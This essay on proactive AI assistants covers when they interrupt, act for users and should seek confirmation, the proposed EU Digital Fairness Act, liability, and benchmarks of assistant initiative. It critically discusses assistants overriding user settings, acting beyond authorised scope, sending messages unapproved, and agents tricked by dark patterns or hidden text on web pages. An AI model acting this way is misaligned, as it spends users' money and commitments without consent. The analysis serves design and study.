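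This is more a reason to personalize thresholds than to abandon them. LookOut could learn how long each person liked to read before it offered help. But an assistant has the least information about new users, who also haven't found the settings yet. It makes sense to start with a high threshold and lower it for people who respond well, because one bad week may lead someone to turn the assistant off for good.

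The calculation also leaves out the harm an interruption can do to people other than the user, as when Elena learns of Maya's treatment from a suggestion about hospital parking. Designers could include this harm, but the software often can't tell who is in the car.

#### Autonomy may not have a price

The most fundamental objection is that people have a right to decide whether software may interrupt them, and that this right shouldn't be weighed against benefits like any other harm. Suppose a driver has turned off spoken suggestions. A designer could assign a penalty of 100 points to an unwelcome interruption, but if a welcome one was worth 4 points, the assistant would still overrule the driver's decision and speak whenever it was more than about 96% sure that the driver would be pleased.

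The smart-home experiment gives this objection some support. Residents wanted to be asked even about changes they would almost certainly accept, partly because undoing a mistake is a nuisance. A large enough penalty for mistakes would account for that. But some also seemed to feel that the decision was theirs to make, which would remain true even if the assistant never made mistakes.

Defenders of the calculation can reply that *p* is the probability that the user wants help, not that help would be good for them, so the rule is already based on what the user wants. This is a fair defence of Horvitz's version, but a weaker one for systems designed to find needs that people haven't expressed. Xie and colleagues hope that future assistants will notice when a user has misunderstood their boss and step in. In a messaging app, such an assistant might interrupt an argument between sisters to explain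 what one of them meant, and even if the explanation were right, neither might want to hear it.

Jung and colleagues want users to be able to postpone, reject or change what an assistant suggests. This gives users control over the outcome, but only after the assistant has interrupted them. To prevent unwanted interruptions as well, a company would have to treat users' settings as fixed limits and use the calculation only within them. A driver who had turned off spoken suggestions would then hear none, however high the software's confidence. The company could make an exception for urgent dangers, such as driving the wrong way up a motorway, but not for conveniences such as a cheap car park near the theatre. It would have to tell drivers about the exception when they chose the setting.

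## Acting for the user: orders, bookings and messages

A driver can ignore a suggestion for a car park near the theatre, but if the assistant has already paid for a space there, the driver has to use it, cancel it or lose the money. Assistants in maps, shopping and messaging apps increasingly act for users like this, so their designers have to decide which actions need the user's permission.

An assistant can suggest an action, such as stopping at a café on the route. It can also prepare one, by putting an oat latte in the basket or drafting a message, and complete it, by paying or sending. A user who changes their mind before completion doesn't have to do anything. Afterwards they have to cancel, return or apologise, and sometimes none of these helps. Companies therefore usually have the assistant ask the user to confirm the specific action just before completing it.

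Preparing an order or booking can have effects even before the user confirms it. If the assistant fills a basket at one café, a driver who might have compared three may settle for that one, much as people keep default settings. Phoning a hairdresser to ask about free appointments takes up the hairdresser's time, whether or not the user books.

### When an action needs permission

The more harm an action could do, the more reason an assistant has to ask the user first. Price is a poor measure of that harm, since a £2 carton of almond milk could put someone with a nut allergy in hospital.

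Some actions are easier to undo than others. A user can usually return shoes, but can cancel a coffee only before the barista makes it, and can't take back a message that someone has read.

An assistant's actions may also harm people other than the user. For example, a restaurant loses money if an assistant books a table that nobody uses, and the user can't accept that risk on the restaurant's behalf.

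Finally, the assistant should consider how far the action is from what the user asked for. "Order my usual from the café on Mill Road" leaves it almost nothing to decide, whereas "I could do with a coffee" leaves open the café, the drink and whether the user wants to order at all. A request can also become outdated, since someone who asked for a product five months ago may have bought it elsewhere.

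An assistant's permission to act depends mainly on whether the user has already decided on that particular action. If someone says "Book the 9.40 to Lisbon for £210", asking whether they are sure adds little, even though the flight is expensive. If they only sigh that they need a holiday, even a free reservation would go too far. How certain the assistant needs to be that the user has decided depends on the action's cost, reversibility and effect on others, much like the thresholds for speaking up.

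### Three everyday cases

Suppose a driver asks for a coffee on the way to work. If they name a café and a drink they have ordered there before, the assistant can reasonably pay without asking, because the worst likely result is a wasted £4. If the assistant picked the café, it should ask first, because it may have misjudged how much of a detour the driver will accept. The driver can't safely read the order on a screen, so the question has to be short and spoken, such as "Oat latte from Mill Road, £4.20, two minutes extra. Order it?"

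In the second case, the oat milk in a weekly grocery order has sold out by the time the shop packs it. Another brand of oat milk at the same price is close to what the customer asked for, but almond milk isn't. The assistant could ask, but the customer may be asleep. Leaving the milk out is usually safest, because the customer can buy some elsewhere, but a parent who has run out of infant formula may prefer almost any brand to none. To avoid guessing, the shop can ask customers when they add a product whether to replace it or leave it out if it sells out.

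Sending a reply in the user's name needs the most care, even though it costs nothing. Suppose the user's sister writes "Can you have Mum on Saturday?" and the assistant drafts "Of course!" Sending this would commit the user to looking after their mother that day, and the sister might cancel her own arrangements. She would also assume that the user had written it. The assistant should show the user the exact wording and wait for approval, however often it has guessed correctly before. An automatic reply such as "I'm driving and will answer later" doesn't need approval each time, because the user agreed to the wording beforehand and it promises very little.

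### What Google and Amazon have deployed

Google's Ask Maps mostly stops before payment. Since August 2026, users in the US have been able to ask it where to order food near home, such as avocado toast and an oat latte. *Google Maps додає агентські функції, зокрема замовлення їжі та бронювання готелів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Ask Maps shows nearby restaurants and, once the user picks one and chooses to order online, fills a basket on a platform such as Square, Toast or Uber Eats. The user can add more items before paying there. For hotels, Ask Maps compares prices and checks availability, but the user books on the partner's website.

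Users can also find restaurants and dishes along their route, according to Sharma's *Google Maps just added a feature that lets you order food* (2026). Leaving payment to the user is a sensible safeguard for someone at home, but a driver travelling alone would have to pull over to pay.

*Google Maps' chatbot can find appointments and call to book them* (Holt, 2026) reports that in November Google added a service that finds appointments and phones businesses to book them. With a phone call, the user has no shopping basket to check before the booking is made. If a hairdresser offers 4.30 instead of 3.00, any assistant making such a call has to accept, refuse or ring back later. The user can largely avoid this problem by giving a range of acceptable times beforehand.

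Amazon's assistant can complete a purchase through Auto-Buy when a product reaches the customer's target price. When Amazon introduced the feature in November 2025, it said it would charge the customer's default payment method, notify them and give them 24 hours to cancel. The customer confirms only once, when setting the target price, and the purchase may come months later. The target price limits what they spend, but they may no longer want the product by then.

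#### Retailers who never agreed to "Buy for Me"

Amazon began testing another feature, Buy for Me, in April 2025. It lets customers buy products from other companies' websites without leaving Amazon's app. The customer checks the address, delivery cost, tax and payment method on an Amazon page and approves the order. An agent then fills in the checkout on the retailer's site.

The customer has clearly given permission, but some retailers have not. In January 2026, CNBC reported that small shops had complained that their products appeared in Amazon's app without their agreement. Some had deliberately stayed off Amazon and learnt of the listings only when orders arrived. Retailers also complained about listings for wrong or sold-out products, which left them to deal with disappointed customers. Amazon replied that the programme brought businesses new customers and that any business could leave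 by sending an email.

Amazon has a point, since most shops welcome another order and don't ask customers what software they used. But a listing also presents a shop's goods to the public, and when the details are wrong, the shop may get the blame for a page it never saw. Retailers who don't know about the listings can't opt out of them.

Amazon went to court over Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity, and obtained a preliminary injunction. A US appeals court set the injunction aside about three months before the Digital Fairness Act proposal, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry. On the evidence before it, the court held that under the federal computer misuse law, the user directing the agent is the person who accesses Amazon's systems. The same reasoning might protect a Buy for Me purchase, which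 a customer directs, but it would be harder to apply to the listings, because Amazon creates those before any customer asks.

### Articles 26 and 27 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that EU rules don't expressly mention using AI to conclude contracts, but that duties to inform consumers still apply. The European consumer organisation BEUC objected in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that current rules assume humans make the decisions. The proposed Act, which also contains the ban on deceptive design, would address this gap in two articles.

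The rules cover "automated systems", which Article 3 defines as software that can act and make decisions with legal effects for its user, including concluding contracts, without human intervention. A system is still covered even if the user chooses to approve every purchase. The definition doesn't depend on what counts as AI under the AI Act, so it may include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules, according to the law firm Bristows (cited in Dolejš, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*).

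Auto-Buy would therefore probably count. Food ordering in Ask Maps is less clear, because the user still has to pay, but booking a haircut by phone may well form a contract. Approval arguably matters most for the reply about Saturday, but the Act would give no protection there, because agreeing to look after one's mother isn't a contract.

Article 26 applies to businesses that offer automated systems to consumers, including shops with their own assistants. On first use, the consumer must choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none. Consumers who choose to confirm only some contracts set the criteria, such as a maximum price. They can change their choice at any time, and the business must send them a record of it that they can keep. Before the consumer approves a contract, the agent must show key information, including the price and who the seller is.

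Suppose someone asks a shopping agent to reorder dishwasher tablets whenever they run low. If they choose the middle level, they might tell it to ask before buying anything over €15.

| What the agent finds | Confirm every contract | Confirm only above €15 | Confirm none |
|---|---|---|---|
| A €12 pack, no conflict of interest | Asks | Buys | Buys |
| An €18 pack, no conflict of interest | Asks | Asks | Buys |
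| A €12 pack whose seller pays the agent's provider | Discloses the payment and asks | Discloses the payment and asks | Discloses the payment and asks |

The last row follows from Article 26(4)(b), which applies when someone pays the company behind the agent to propose a purchase, or when that company has another conflict of interest involving the seller. The agent must then disclose the conflict and ask the consumer to confirm, whatever level they chose. The aim is to prevent "double agents", which seem to work for the buyer while also serving the seller. Busch, whose work the Commission used in its impact assessment, considers the rules on agents the most innovative part of the proposal.

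This disclosure may not do much to warn users. In the book-buying experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels together had little effect on what people chose, and a user who sees the same notice with every order will probably stop reading it. But the rule gives companies a reason to refuse such payments. As Legal 500 points out, an agent funded by subscriptions could buy without asking, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time. A company that wants to offer fully automatic shopping would have to give up the commissions, and users would benefit even if they never read a disclosure.

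It is less clear how the rule would apply to a shop's own assistant. Amazon earns money from almost everything it sells, so if any profit counted as a conflict of interest, its assistant would have to ask before almost every purchase. If only special payments or favoured brands counted, customers would have much less protection.

Article 27 reduces the information duties when both sides of a transaction use automated systems. Article 26 doesn't cover financial services, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that takes out a loan.

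If Parliament and the Council adopt the Act, the rules will apply 12 months after it enters into force. That is little time to redesign so many interfaces, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog observes. Any breach would automatically count as an unfair practice. Requiring users to make a choice on first use prevents companies from making full autonomy the default. But people would have to choose before they had seen the agent make a mistake, and many will pick whichever option gets them to their shopping fastest. This supports Domínguez de Olazábal's objection that the Act leaves users with too much of the work.

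### Do people read what they approve?

Confirmation protects users only if they notice when something is wrong. Some of the best evidence comes from browser warnings. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. When the browser couldn't verify that a connection was secure, Chrome users continued anyway 70% of the time and Firefox users 33%.

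The difference between the browsers suggests that design affects whether users heed warnings. Firefox required more clicks, but by default it saved a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome repeated the warning. Chrome users may have learned to ignore warnings because they saw so many about harmless sites. But the comparison isn't an experiment, and people who chose Firefox may have been more careful to begin with.

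Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of requests for permission. Some of these approvals are probably habit, but the figure alone can't show how many. If 93% of the requests were reasonable, an attentive user would also approve 93% of them. A better test would insert clearly wrong requests and count how many people approve them.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that experienced users of Claude Code have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. New users let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A shopper whose tablets arrive automatically has little to watch, unlike a programmer, who can follow an agent's work on a screen.

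#### Asking less often

A company can make confirmations more useful by asking for fewer of them. Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases a year, and five are mistakes, two costing £200 each and three costing £5 each. If it asks the user to confirm all 100, the user gets careless and catches 30% of the mistakes, which saves £124.50 on average. If it asks only about the ten purchases over £50, the user reads more carefully and catches 80% of the expensive mistakes. That saves £320 on average with a tenth of the interruptions, although the three cheap mistakes get through.

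These numbers are invented, but they show why a spending limit can protect people better than constant questions. The limit needs to apply to the total as well as each order, because otherwise an agent could make thirty purchases of £49. A limit also does nothing about the almond milk, so the user needs to be able to exclude ingredients too.

Batching combines several decisions into one. For example, a shop can show all the replacements in a grocery order on a single screen, which makes an odd replacement easier to spot. But if that screen has one large "Approve all" button, people may read it no more carefully than they read separate questions. The shop could list the unusual replacements first and ask about those individually.

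An undo period lets the assistant act first and gives the user time to cancel. It works well for an online order that hasn't left the warehouse, and Amazon's 24-hour undo period gives the user plenty of time. Gmail can hold an email back for up to 30 seconds after the user presses send, which helps with a typo but not if the user doesn't know that the assistant sent anything. An undo period therefore needs a notification that the user will see in time, and it can't replace asking for approval before sending a message.

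Technical limits can also reduce how often an assistant has to ask permission. In 2025, Anthropic found in internal use that confining Claude Code to certain files and network connections cut permission requests by 84%. A shop could let its agent fill a cart freely but give it no way to pay more than the user's spending limit. That limit would hold even if the model misunderstood the request.

### Agents that meet dark patterns

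An agent that shops on other companies' websites also meets dark patterns, which are designs made to mislead people. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents avoid them. The researchers used a browser extension to insert dark patterns into 55 real websites, including shops, restaurants and travel companies, while a person or agent was using them. This let them show every person and agent the same tricks. On one page, for example, they added a fake "Start building your pizza" button marked "Sponsored", and clicking it counted as falling for the trick.

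The benchmark has 313 tasks with 123 versions of nine kinds of dark pattern. Twenty-nine people and five agents took part, and most of the people didn't realise that the researchers had added anything. People and agents had similar weaknesses.

| How often people and agents avoided the pattern | Dark patterns |
|---|---|
| Less than half the time | Options selected in advance, confusing wording, hidden information |
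| More than 85% of the time | Misleading prominence, wording that shames people for refusing, forced action, fake reviews or popularity |

The tricks that worked best were the ones that were hard to notice. A guilt-inducing button is easy to see, but a shopper can buy a preselected insurance policy without realising it. Such hidden extras are also common at the checkout. When an agent asks for approval, it should therefore list everything in the final basket and the full amount. If it asked only "Buy the headphones for £60?", the user wouldn't know about the £8 protection plan that the agent had failed to untick.

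The study left out nagging and other patterns that have no fixed form on the page, so it can't show whether an agent would be better than a person at refusing the same offer ten times. An agent seems likely to be better, since it doesn't get tired.

Agents did worse on another benchmark, DECEPTICON (Phil Cuvin, Hao Zhu and Diyi Yang, 2025), where dark patterns succeeded against them in more than 70% of 700 web tasks, compared with 31% for people. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were more vulnerable, so improvements in general ability may not solve the problem. Both studies tested models that have since been replaced, and their tasks differ too much to combine the figures. Given both results, users can't assume an agent will be harder to trick than they are.

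Consumer law protects people from many of these tricks, but Busch points out that agents lack the same protection. If a page misleads an agent with something no person would fall for, such as text that only software reads, the buyer could struggle to show that the shop deceived a consumer.

### Developers' rules on side effects

Model developers also have rules about what their agents may do without asking. The late 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec require an agent to work within an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers what it may work towards, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. The agent should limit side effects, such as spending money or contacting people, to what the user would accept, prefer reversible steps, and ask when it isn't sure. It may not adopt further goals of its own, however useful they seem.

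Under these rules, an agent that has permission to buy a train ticket shouldn't also join the railway's loyalty scheme to get a discount. Joining might save the user £5, but it would also give the railway their personal details and create an account they didn't ask for. The agent could mention the discount and let the user choose.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should similarly stay within what its users and host companies have asked for and authorised. Because stopping can waste a lot of time during long tasks, Claude should also look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question while it continues with something else, or making choices that people can easily reverse. It should be especially careful with destructive actions, and pausing is usually most worthwhile just before one.

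These rules fit the four considerations well, but a model can follow them only if it has enough information about what an action will do. A website may hide the fact that a hotel rate is non-refundable, and the model may lack the context to predict that replying "Of course!" will lead a user's sister to cancel a carer. The host company knows more about its own app, so it should mark which tools spend money or contact other people, and its software should require confirmation before they run. A shop that relied on the model's judgement alone would have no protection when the model got it wrong.

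### Who answers for a mistaken order

Suppose a user asks for one box of dishwasher tablets and the agent orders ten. The seller did nothing wrong and may already have shipped all ten. The host company built the agent, and a model developer trained the model that misread the request.

The seller can usually treat an assistant's order as valid, at least at first. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The EU proposal also treats an agent following a consumer's instructions as acting for that consumer. The appeals court's ruling on Perplexity doesn't settle who pays for a wrong order, because it was about who accessed Amazon's computers.

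According to the proposal's recitals, consumers keep their ordinary rights when an agent buys for them, even when it acts fully autonomously. In the EU, people can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, so the user could return the nine extra boxes, though perhaps at their own expense. This right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly or a hotel room for particular dates. Most of what Ask Maps helps people order or book is therefore exempt, which makes a mistake there harder to reverse than one in Amazon's shop.

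If the seller can keep the money, the user may be able to recover it from the host company, as a 2024 Canadian case suggests. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. British guidance also treats a business as being as responsible for its AI agent as for an employee. However, Air Canada's chatbot misstated its own company's policy, which is easier to judge than an agent's choice between two products from other sellers.

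Busch notes that existing rules barely address who bears the risk when an assistant makes a wrong purchase. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, a joint statement by four British regulators published in October 2026, covers how existing law applies to personal agents. In the UK at least, the answer to who bears that risk will therefore probably develop from current rules.

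A fair division of losses would follow what the user decided. If they set a limit of €15 and the agent bought a €14 pack they disliked, they bear the loss, as they would if they had picked it themselves. If the agent bought ten boxes instead of one, the host company should pay, because it could have required a confirmation for unusual quantities and can spread the cost across all its customers. It can claim from the model developer if their contract allows it. A user who tapped "Approve" should keep this protection unless the screen clearly showed ten boxes and the full price.

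## How to measure whether an assistant takes the right amount of initiative

Most tests of AI agents measure task success, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly. This works when someone has asked for the task, but it can't show whether an assistant takes the right amount of initiative. An assistant that correctly reserves a parking space would count as successful even if the driver already had one. An assistant that rightly stays silent would get no credit, because it has no task to complete.

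*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 models follow instructions and how well they judge what to do without them. The models used a simulated Android phone with 23 apps, including shopping, food delivery and messaging. Some tasks came with clear instructions. In 64 others, the agent had to decide whether to act, ask or stay silent based only on the time, the place, the screen and a log of the user's past behaviour. MAI-UI-8B, a small model built to operate phones, completed all the easier instructed tasks but handled about a fifth of the uninstructed cases correctly. Qwen3.5-9B completed 12.5% of the harder instructed tasks but handled 65.6% of the uninstructed cases correctly.

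The benchmark therefore reports separately how often an agent acts when it should, stays silent when it should, and stops after a refusal. Qwen3.5-397B stayed silent in 73.7% of the cases that called for silence and stopped after 75% of refusals, but acted in only 31.8% of the cases that called for action. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model overall, had the opposite weakness. In the uninstructed cases, 60% of its failures were unwarranted interventions and 20% were missed opportunities.

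### Counting welcome and unwelcome interventions

Suppose a map assistant could speak at 1,000 moments over 20 hours of driving, and the driver wants help at 50 of them. The assistant speaks at 80% of those 50 moments and at 10% of the other 950.

| | Assistant speaks | Assistant stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Driver wants help | 40 | 10 |
| Driver doesn't want help | 95 | 855 |

Recall is the share of wanted moments at which the assistant speaks, here 80%. Precision is the share of its interventions that the driver wanted, here 40 out of 135, or about 30%. The assistant is fairly unlikely to speak at any given unwanted moment, but there are 19 times as many unwanted moments as wanted ones, so most of its interventions are unwanted.

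Overall accuracy would hide this. The assistant makes the right decision at 89.5% of moments, but an assistant that never spoke would score 95%.

With the 4-point gain and 6-point loss from the earlier parking example, this assistant would lose 410 points over the 20 hours. It would do more good than harm only if its precision exceeded the same 60% threshold. If it still caught 40 of the 50 wanted moments, it would have to limit itself to 26 unwelcome interventions, which is fewer than 3% of the wrong moments.

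Drivers experience interruptions over time, so a test should also count false interruptions per hour. *Elementary, My Dear Watson* (2025), a paper on detecting keywords in brain recordings, gives a formula that works for any kind of alarm:

false alarms per hour = *R* × λ × (1/*P* − 1)

*R* is recall, *P* is precision and λ is the number of wanted moments per hour. The driver has 2.5 wanted moments per hour, so the formula gives 4.75 false interruptions an hour, or about one every 13 minutes. If the same 1,000 moments were spread over 100 hours, precision would still be 30%, but the driver would hear a false interruption only about once an hour.

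A designer can also start from the number of false alarms users will tolerate and measure how often the assistant helps within that limit. *PROVIA* (2026) does this for an assistant that watches people follow a procedure and points out mistakes. With its threshold set to allow one false alarm every ten minutes, the assistant caught about 15% of the mistakes in a collection of cooking videos, which was the best result among the systems compared at that limit.

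#### A real base rate

*When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) studies an assistant that listens to a conversation and occasionally shows its wearer a hint of one to three words, such as a name they are trying to remember. Of 28,058 pauses in the test conversations, 11.96% called for a hint. A small model trained to decide when to give one caught 84% of the pauses that called for a hint (recall), and 76% of the pauses it chose did call for one (precision).

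This is much better than the hypothetical map assistant, partly because the model spoke at only 3.5% of the moments when people didn't need help, and partly because people needed help more often. If they had needed it at only 5% of pauses, the same model's precision would have been about 56%. So a company can't apply one app's precision figure to another without knowing how often users need help in each.

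A well-timed hint also has to be correct. Only 24% of the hints shown came at the right moment and matched the reference hint exactly, a strict standard that counts near-synonyms as errors. With a tighter limit on false alarms, this figure rose to 30%, but the share of needed hints that the assistant delivered correctly fell from 26% to 21%.

#### Memory makes false alarms more common

An assistant that brings up things from memory has more chances to be wrong as it learns more about the user. If each irrelevant memory has a small chance *p* of looking relevant, and these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *N* irrelevant memories causes a false alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. A chance of 0.64% per memory gives a false-alarm rate of 5% with 8 memories, but almost 100% with 2,048.

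In *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested a fixed threshold for speaking up on recorded chat histories. It caused false alarms 5% of the time with 8 stored memories and 84% to 100% of the time with 2,048. They reduced the problem by having the assistant speak only when the current message matched a stored memory unusually well compared with the user's earlier messages. This kept false alarms at 3% to 6% on one set of conversations but was less reliable on another. A test on a new account may therefore be a poor predictor of how the assistant will behave after a year.

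### PITCH: asking the people in the conversation

Precision and recall treat each moment separately, but a suggestion that is unwelcome now may be welcome two minutes later. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced PITCH, a benchmark that measures this kind of timing in group chats.

The researchers recruited 89 people, who held 35 unscripted typed conversations in groups of two to four. The groups spent 15 to 25 minutes planning a trip or event, or discussing a research topic. Afterwards the participants reread the chat and wrote factual messages that an AI could usefully have contributed, such as the price of a train or a cheaper place to eat. They could use search and AI to help draft these messages.

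Each group member then marked the best point for each message to appear and the range of acceptable points, or said that it should not appear at all. Finally, they saw each other's choices and could change their own. They kept their original best point in 85% of the judgments they revisited. This process produced 1,091 judgments on 384 messages.

Wang and colleagues tested 15 models in 28 configurations, with and without extended reasoning. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and eight others, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. Each model received the finished messages and only had to decide when to send them.

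In the first and most realistic version, the model saw the chat one turn at a time and had to decide after each turn whether to send the message, with no way to take it back. In the second, it could see five turns ahead, and in the third, it saw the whole conversation before choosing. People who had not been in the chats also did the first version.

| Who chose the moment | Matched someone's best point | Within someone's acceptable range | Within everyone's acceptable range |
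|---|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Models, seeing five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, seeing the whole chat | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Outsiders, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

The last column covers only the 296 messages for which everyone's ranges overlapped.

The models' main mistake was speaking too soon. In the live version, 46.4% of their messages came earlier than anyone found acceptable, and only 1% came later than anyone found acceptable. Outsiders also spoke too early, but less often (39.7%). On average, models sent a message about a quarter of the way through the conversation, while participants would have placed it about halfway.

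Models may speak too early partly because they treat a relevant message as a well-timed one. Another model classified the reasons they gave for speaking, and 92.8% were that the message was relevant at that point. Only 0.14% were about whether a later moment might be better. The procedure also makes early mistakes likely, because the model has to decide again after each turn whether to wait. Even a model with a 5% chance of wrongly speaking after each turn would have a 72% chance of doing so within 25 turns. The outsiders faced the same difficulty, and so would an assistant in a real chat.

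The averages don't show how much the models differed. Gemini 3.6 Flash with extended reasoning matched someone's best point 32.8% of the time in the live version, well above the outsiders' average, while gpt-oss-120b with reasoning matched it 6.2% of the time. So the results don't show that people are generally better at this than models.

#### Why one correct moment is not enough

Earlier benchmarks usually treat only one point in a conversation as the right time for the assistant to speak, often in conversations written partly or wholly by a model. PITCH shows that this can be unfair. In one chat, a suggestion about snacks made sense when someone first mentioned food and again when the subject came up much later. A benchmark that accepted only the first moment would count a suggestion at the second as an error.

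Even after discussion, two participants in the same chat chose exactly the same best point only 40.6% of the time. If a benchmark accepted only one participant's best point, the others in the chat would fail it more often than they passed. Participants' best points fell within each other's acceptable ranges 76.1% of the time, so a range is a much fairer target.

PITCH also has limits. Participants read the whole conversation before choosing when a message should appear, and nobody received the messages during it, so the benchmark can't show whether a message would have helped or changed what people said next. The conversations were in English, mostly among people with university connections in the US. A typical message was 67 words long, compared with 10 for a typical turn in the chat, and a message that long might annoy a family group no matter when it appeared.

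The benchmark also provides little evidence about whether an assistant should speak at all. Only 44 of the 1,091 judgments were against showing a message, which is unsurprising because participants wrote the messages to be useful. An assistant in WhatsApp would have to stay silent far more often.

### Tests in teamwork, shops and daily routines

#### ProACT

*ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant can tell when a group needs help working together. The system looks for eight kinds of problem, such as a forgotten budget, a discussion that keeps repeating itself or a plan with nobody responsible for it. If it finds one that the group isn't already solving, it writes a short message; otherwise it stays silent.

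The benchmark has 3,244 cases, and in half of them the assistant should stay silent. Most come from public software discussions and recorded meetings, and 800 are synthetic. Several language models labelled the cases, then two doctoral students reviewed those that were unclear or had conflicting labels.

With each of five models, ProACT scored better on every measure than an ordinary assistant that just wrote the next message. Another model judged the results. With Kimi K2.5, it rated 87% of ProACT's decisions appropriate, compared with 22% of the ordinary assistant's. However, the comparison favoured ProACT, because an assistant that writes a message every time can hardly show restraint.

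With GPT-5.4, ProACT still spoke in 39.3% of the cases labelled for silence. Its other results imply that it spoke in about 71% of those labelled for intervention. The benchmark was split evenly between the two, so nearly two thirds of ProACT's messages came at the right time. In the map example, where people want help at 50 of 1,000 moments, the same rates would produce about 36 welcome interventions and 373 unwelcome ones. A balanced benchmark can therefore make an assistant seem less intrusive than it would be in use, although the real result could be better than this estimate because silence may be an easier choice at ordinary moments than in the benchmark's cases.

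#### A shop assistant that can hold back

*See, Foresee, Act* (Zhang, Min and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar choice in physical shops. From a few video frames of a customer, a model has to choose whether to greet them, ask what they need, give information, recommend a product or leave them alone ("Hold"). A customer who keeps comparing two labels may want an explanation or may just want to read them.

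The model first describes what it sees and what the customer probably wants. It then predicts and compares the outcomes of five options, including doing nothing (Hold). On 509 mostly synthetic test cases, it chose the preferred option 63.7% of the time with these predictions and 45.4% without them. Removing only the prediction for Hold lowered accuracy to 47.9%, even though the model could still choose that option. Apparently, the model needed the benefits of staying silent spelled out as explicitly as those of speaking.

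GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 69% and 70% on the synthetic cases, but only 23% and 26% on filmed scenes that paid participants had acted out in real shops. The specialised model scored 63% on the filmed scenes. The comparison is rough because the general models' results cover 237 scenes and the specialised model's cover all 418. Still, random guessing among the five options would score 20%, so success on synthetic scenes didn't guarantee success on filmed ones.

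The overall score also gives every mistake the same weight, so asking a question when a short explanation would have been better counts as much as approaching someone who wanted to be left alone. The preferred options came from sales rules and sales experts, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger intention to buy is no substitute for the customer's welfare. Customers themselves should therefore decide whether Hold was right.

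#### Learning from 1,000 simulated people

In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used simulated people both to train and to test an assistant. They gave GPT-4.1 the profiles of 1,000 fictional adults, based on US census statistics, and had it write a week of activities for each. The model then played these people reacting to an assistant's suggestions and explaining when they wanted help, how much control they wanted to keep and how they liked to be addressed. This produced about 100,000 training examples for a model small enough to run on a phone.

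The study measures timing as the share of moments when the assistant's decision to speak or stay silent matches what the user wants. Training raised this share from 0.14 to 0.82 on average. A second measure averages the user's ratings of timing, intrusiveness, usefulness, relevance and respect for their control, but it covers only the moments when the assistant speaks. The untrained model scored 0.80 on this measure, even though its decisions about when to speak were usually wrong. Ratings of an assistant's suggestions are therefore a poor substitute for a measure that also covers the moments when it stays silent.

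Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of personas from 10 to 100, and going to 1,000 brought no clear gain. The extra personas may have had much the same preferences as the first hundred.

Thirty-four real people also viewed storyboards of everyday situations, each with one reply from the personalised assistant and one from an ordinary assistant. They preferred the personalised reply in 62% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Participants could judge whether a reply seemed well timed, but they were not interrupted themselves.

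### What can make the scores misleading

**Simulated users.** Xuan and colleagues tested the same trained assistant with three different models playing the user.

| Model playing the user | Timing | Rating of interactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.875 | 0.923 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.404 | 0.946 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.546 | 0.619 |

The assistant's timing was best with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user, and GPT-4.1 had also produced the assistant's training data. With Llama as the simulated user, timing was worst but ratings were highest. A company could therefore make its assistant look good or bad by its choice of simulator. Simulated users help testers find faults cheaply and repeat a test under the same conditions, but they can't show how many real people the assistant would annoy.

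In the ProACT study, the ordinary assistant based on GPT-5.4 spoke in every case where it was labelled as needing to stay silent, yet the language model used as a judge rated only 34.8% of those messages inappropriate. The judge may have been too lenient, or many of the labels may have been wrong, since silence is sometimes optional.

Talukder and Haque compared several automatic scores with human ratings of the same hints. The best judging model's scores had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.67 with the human ratings, depending on which assistant wrote the hints. Agreement was much weaker when the researchers reconstructed the judge's instructions from published definitions instead of using the original wording. The human evidence is also limited, because they stopped the rating early and one person did most of it. A judging model is most useful for assessing how a suggestion is worded. Ordinary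 software can check whether the assistant spoke, paid or sent something.

Companies can easily count how often users accept a suggestion, but this measure can reward an assistant for pressuring them. Suppose an app offers a feature to 100 people and 30 accept. It asks the other 70 again and 12 accept, then asks the remaining 58 and 8 accept. The share of people who have accepted rises from 30% to 50%, which looks like progress, but the number of refused offers rises from 70 to 178.

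Measuring the share of offers people accept would expose the repeated requests, but not persuasion like that in the book-buying experiment. A test should therefore also count cancellations and returns, and ask people later whether they are glad the assistant spoke up. Tests for dark patterns can check how the assistant got people to accept.

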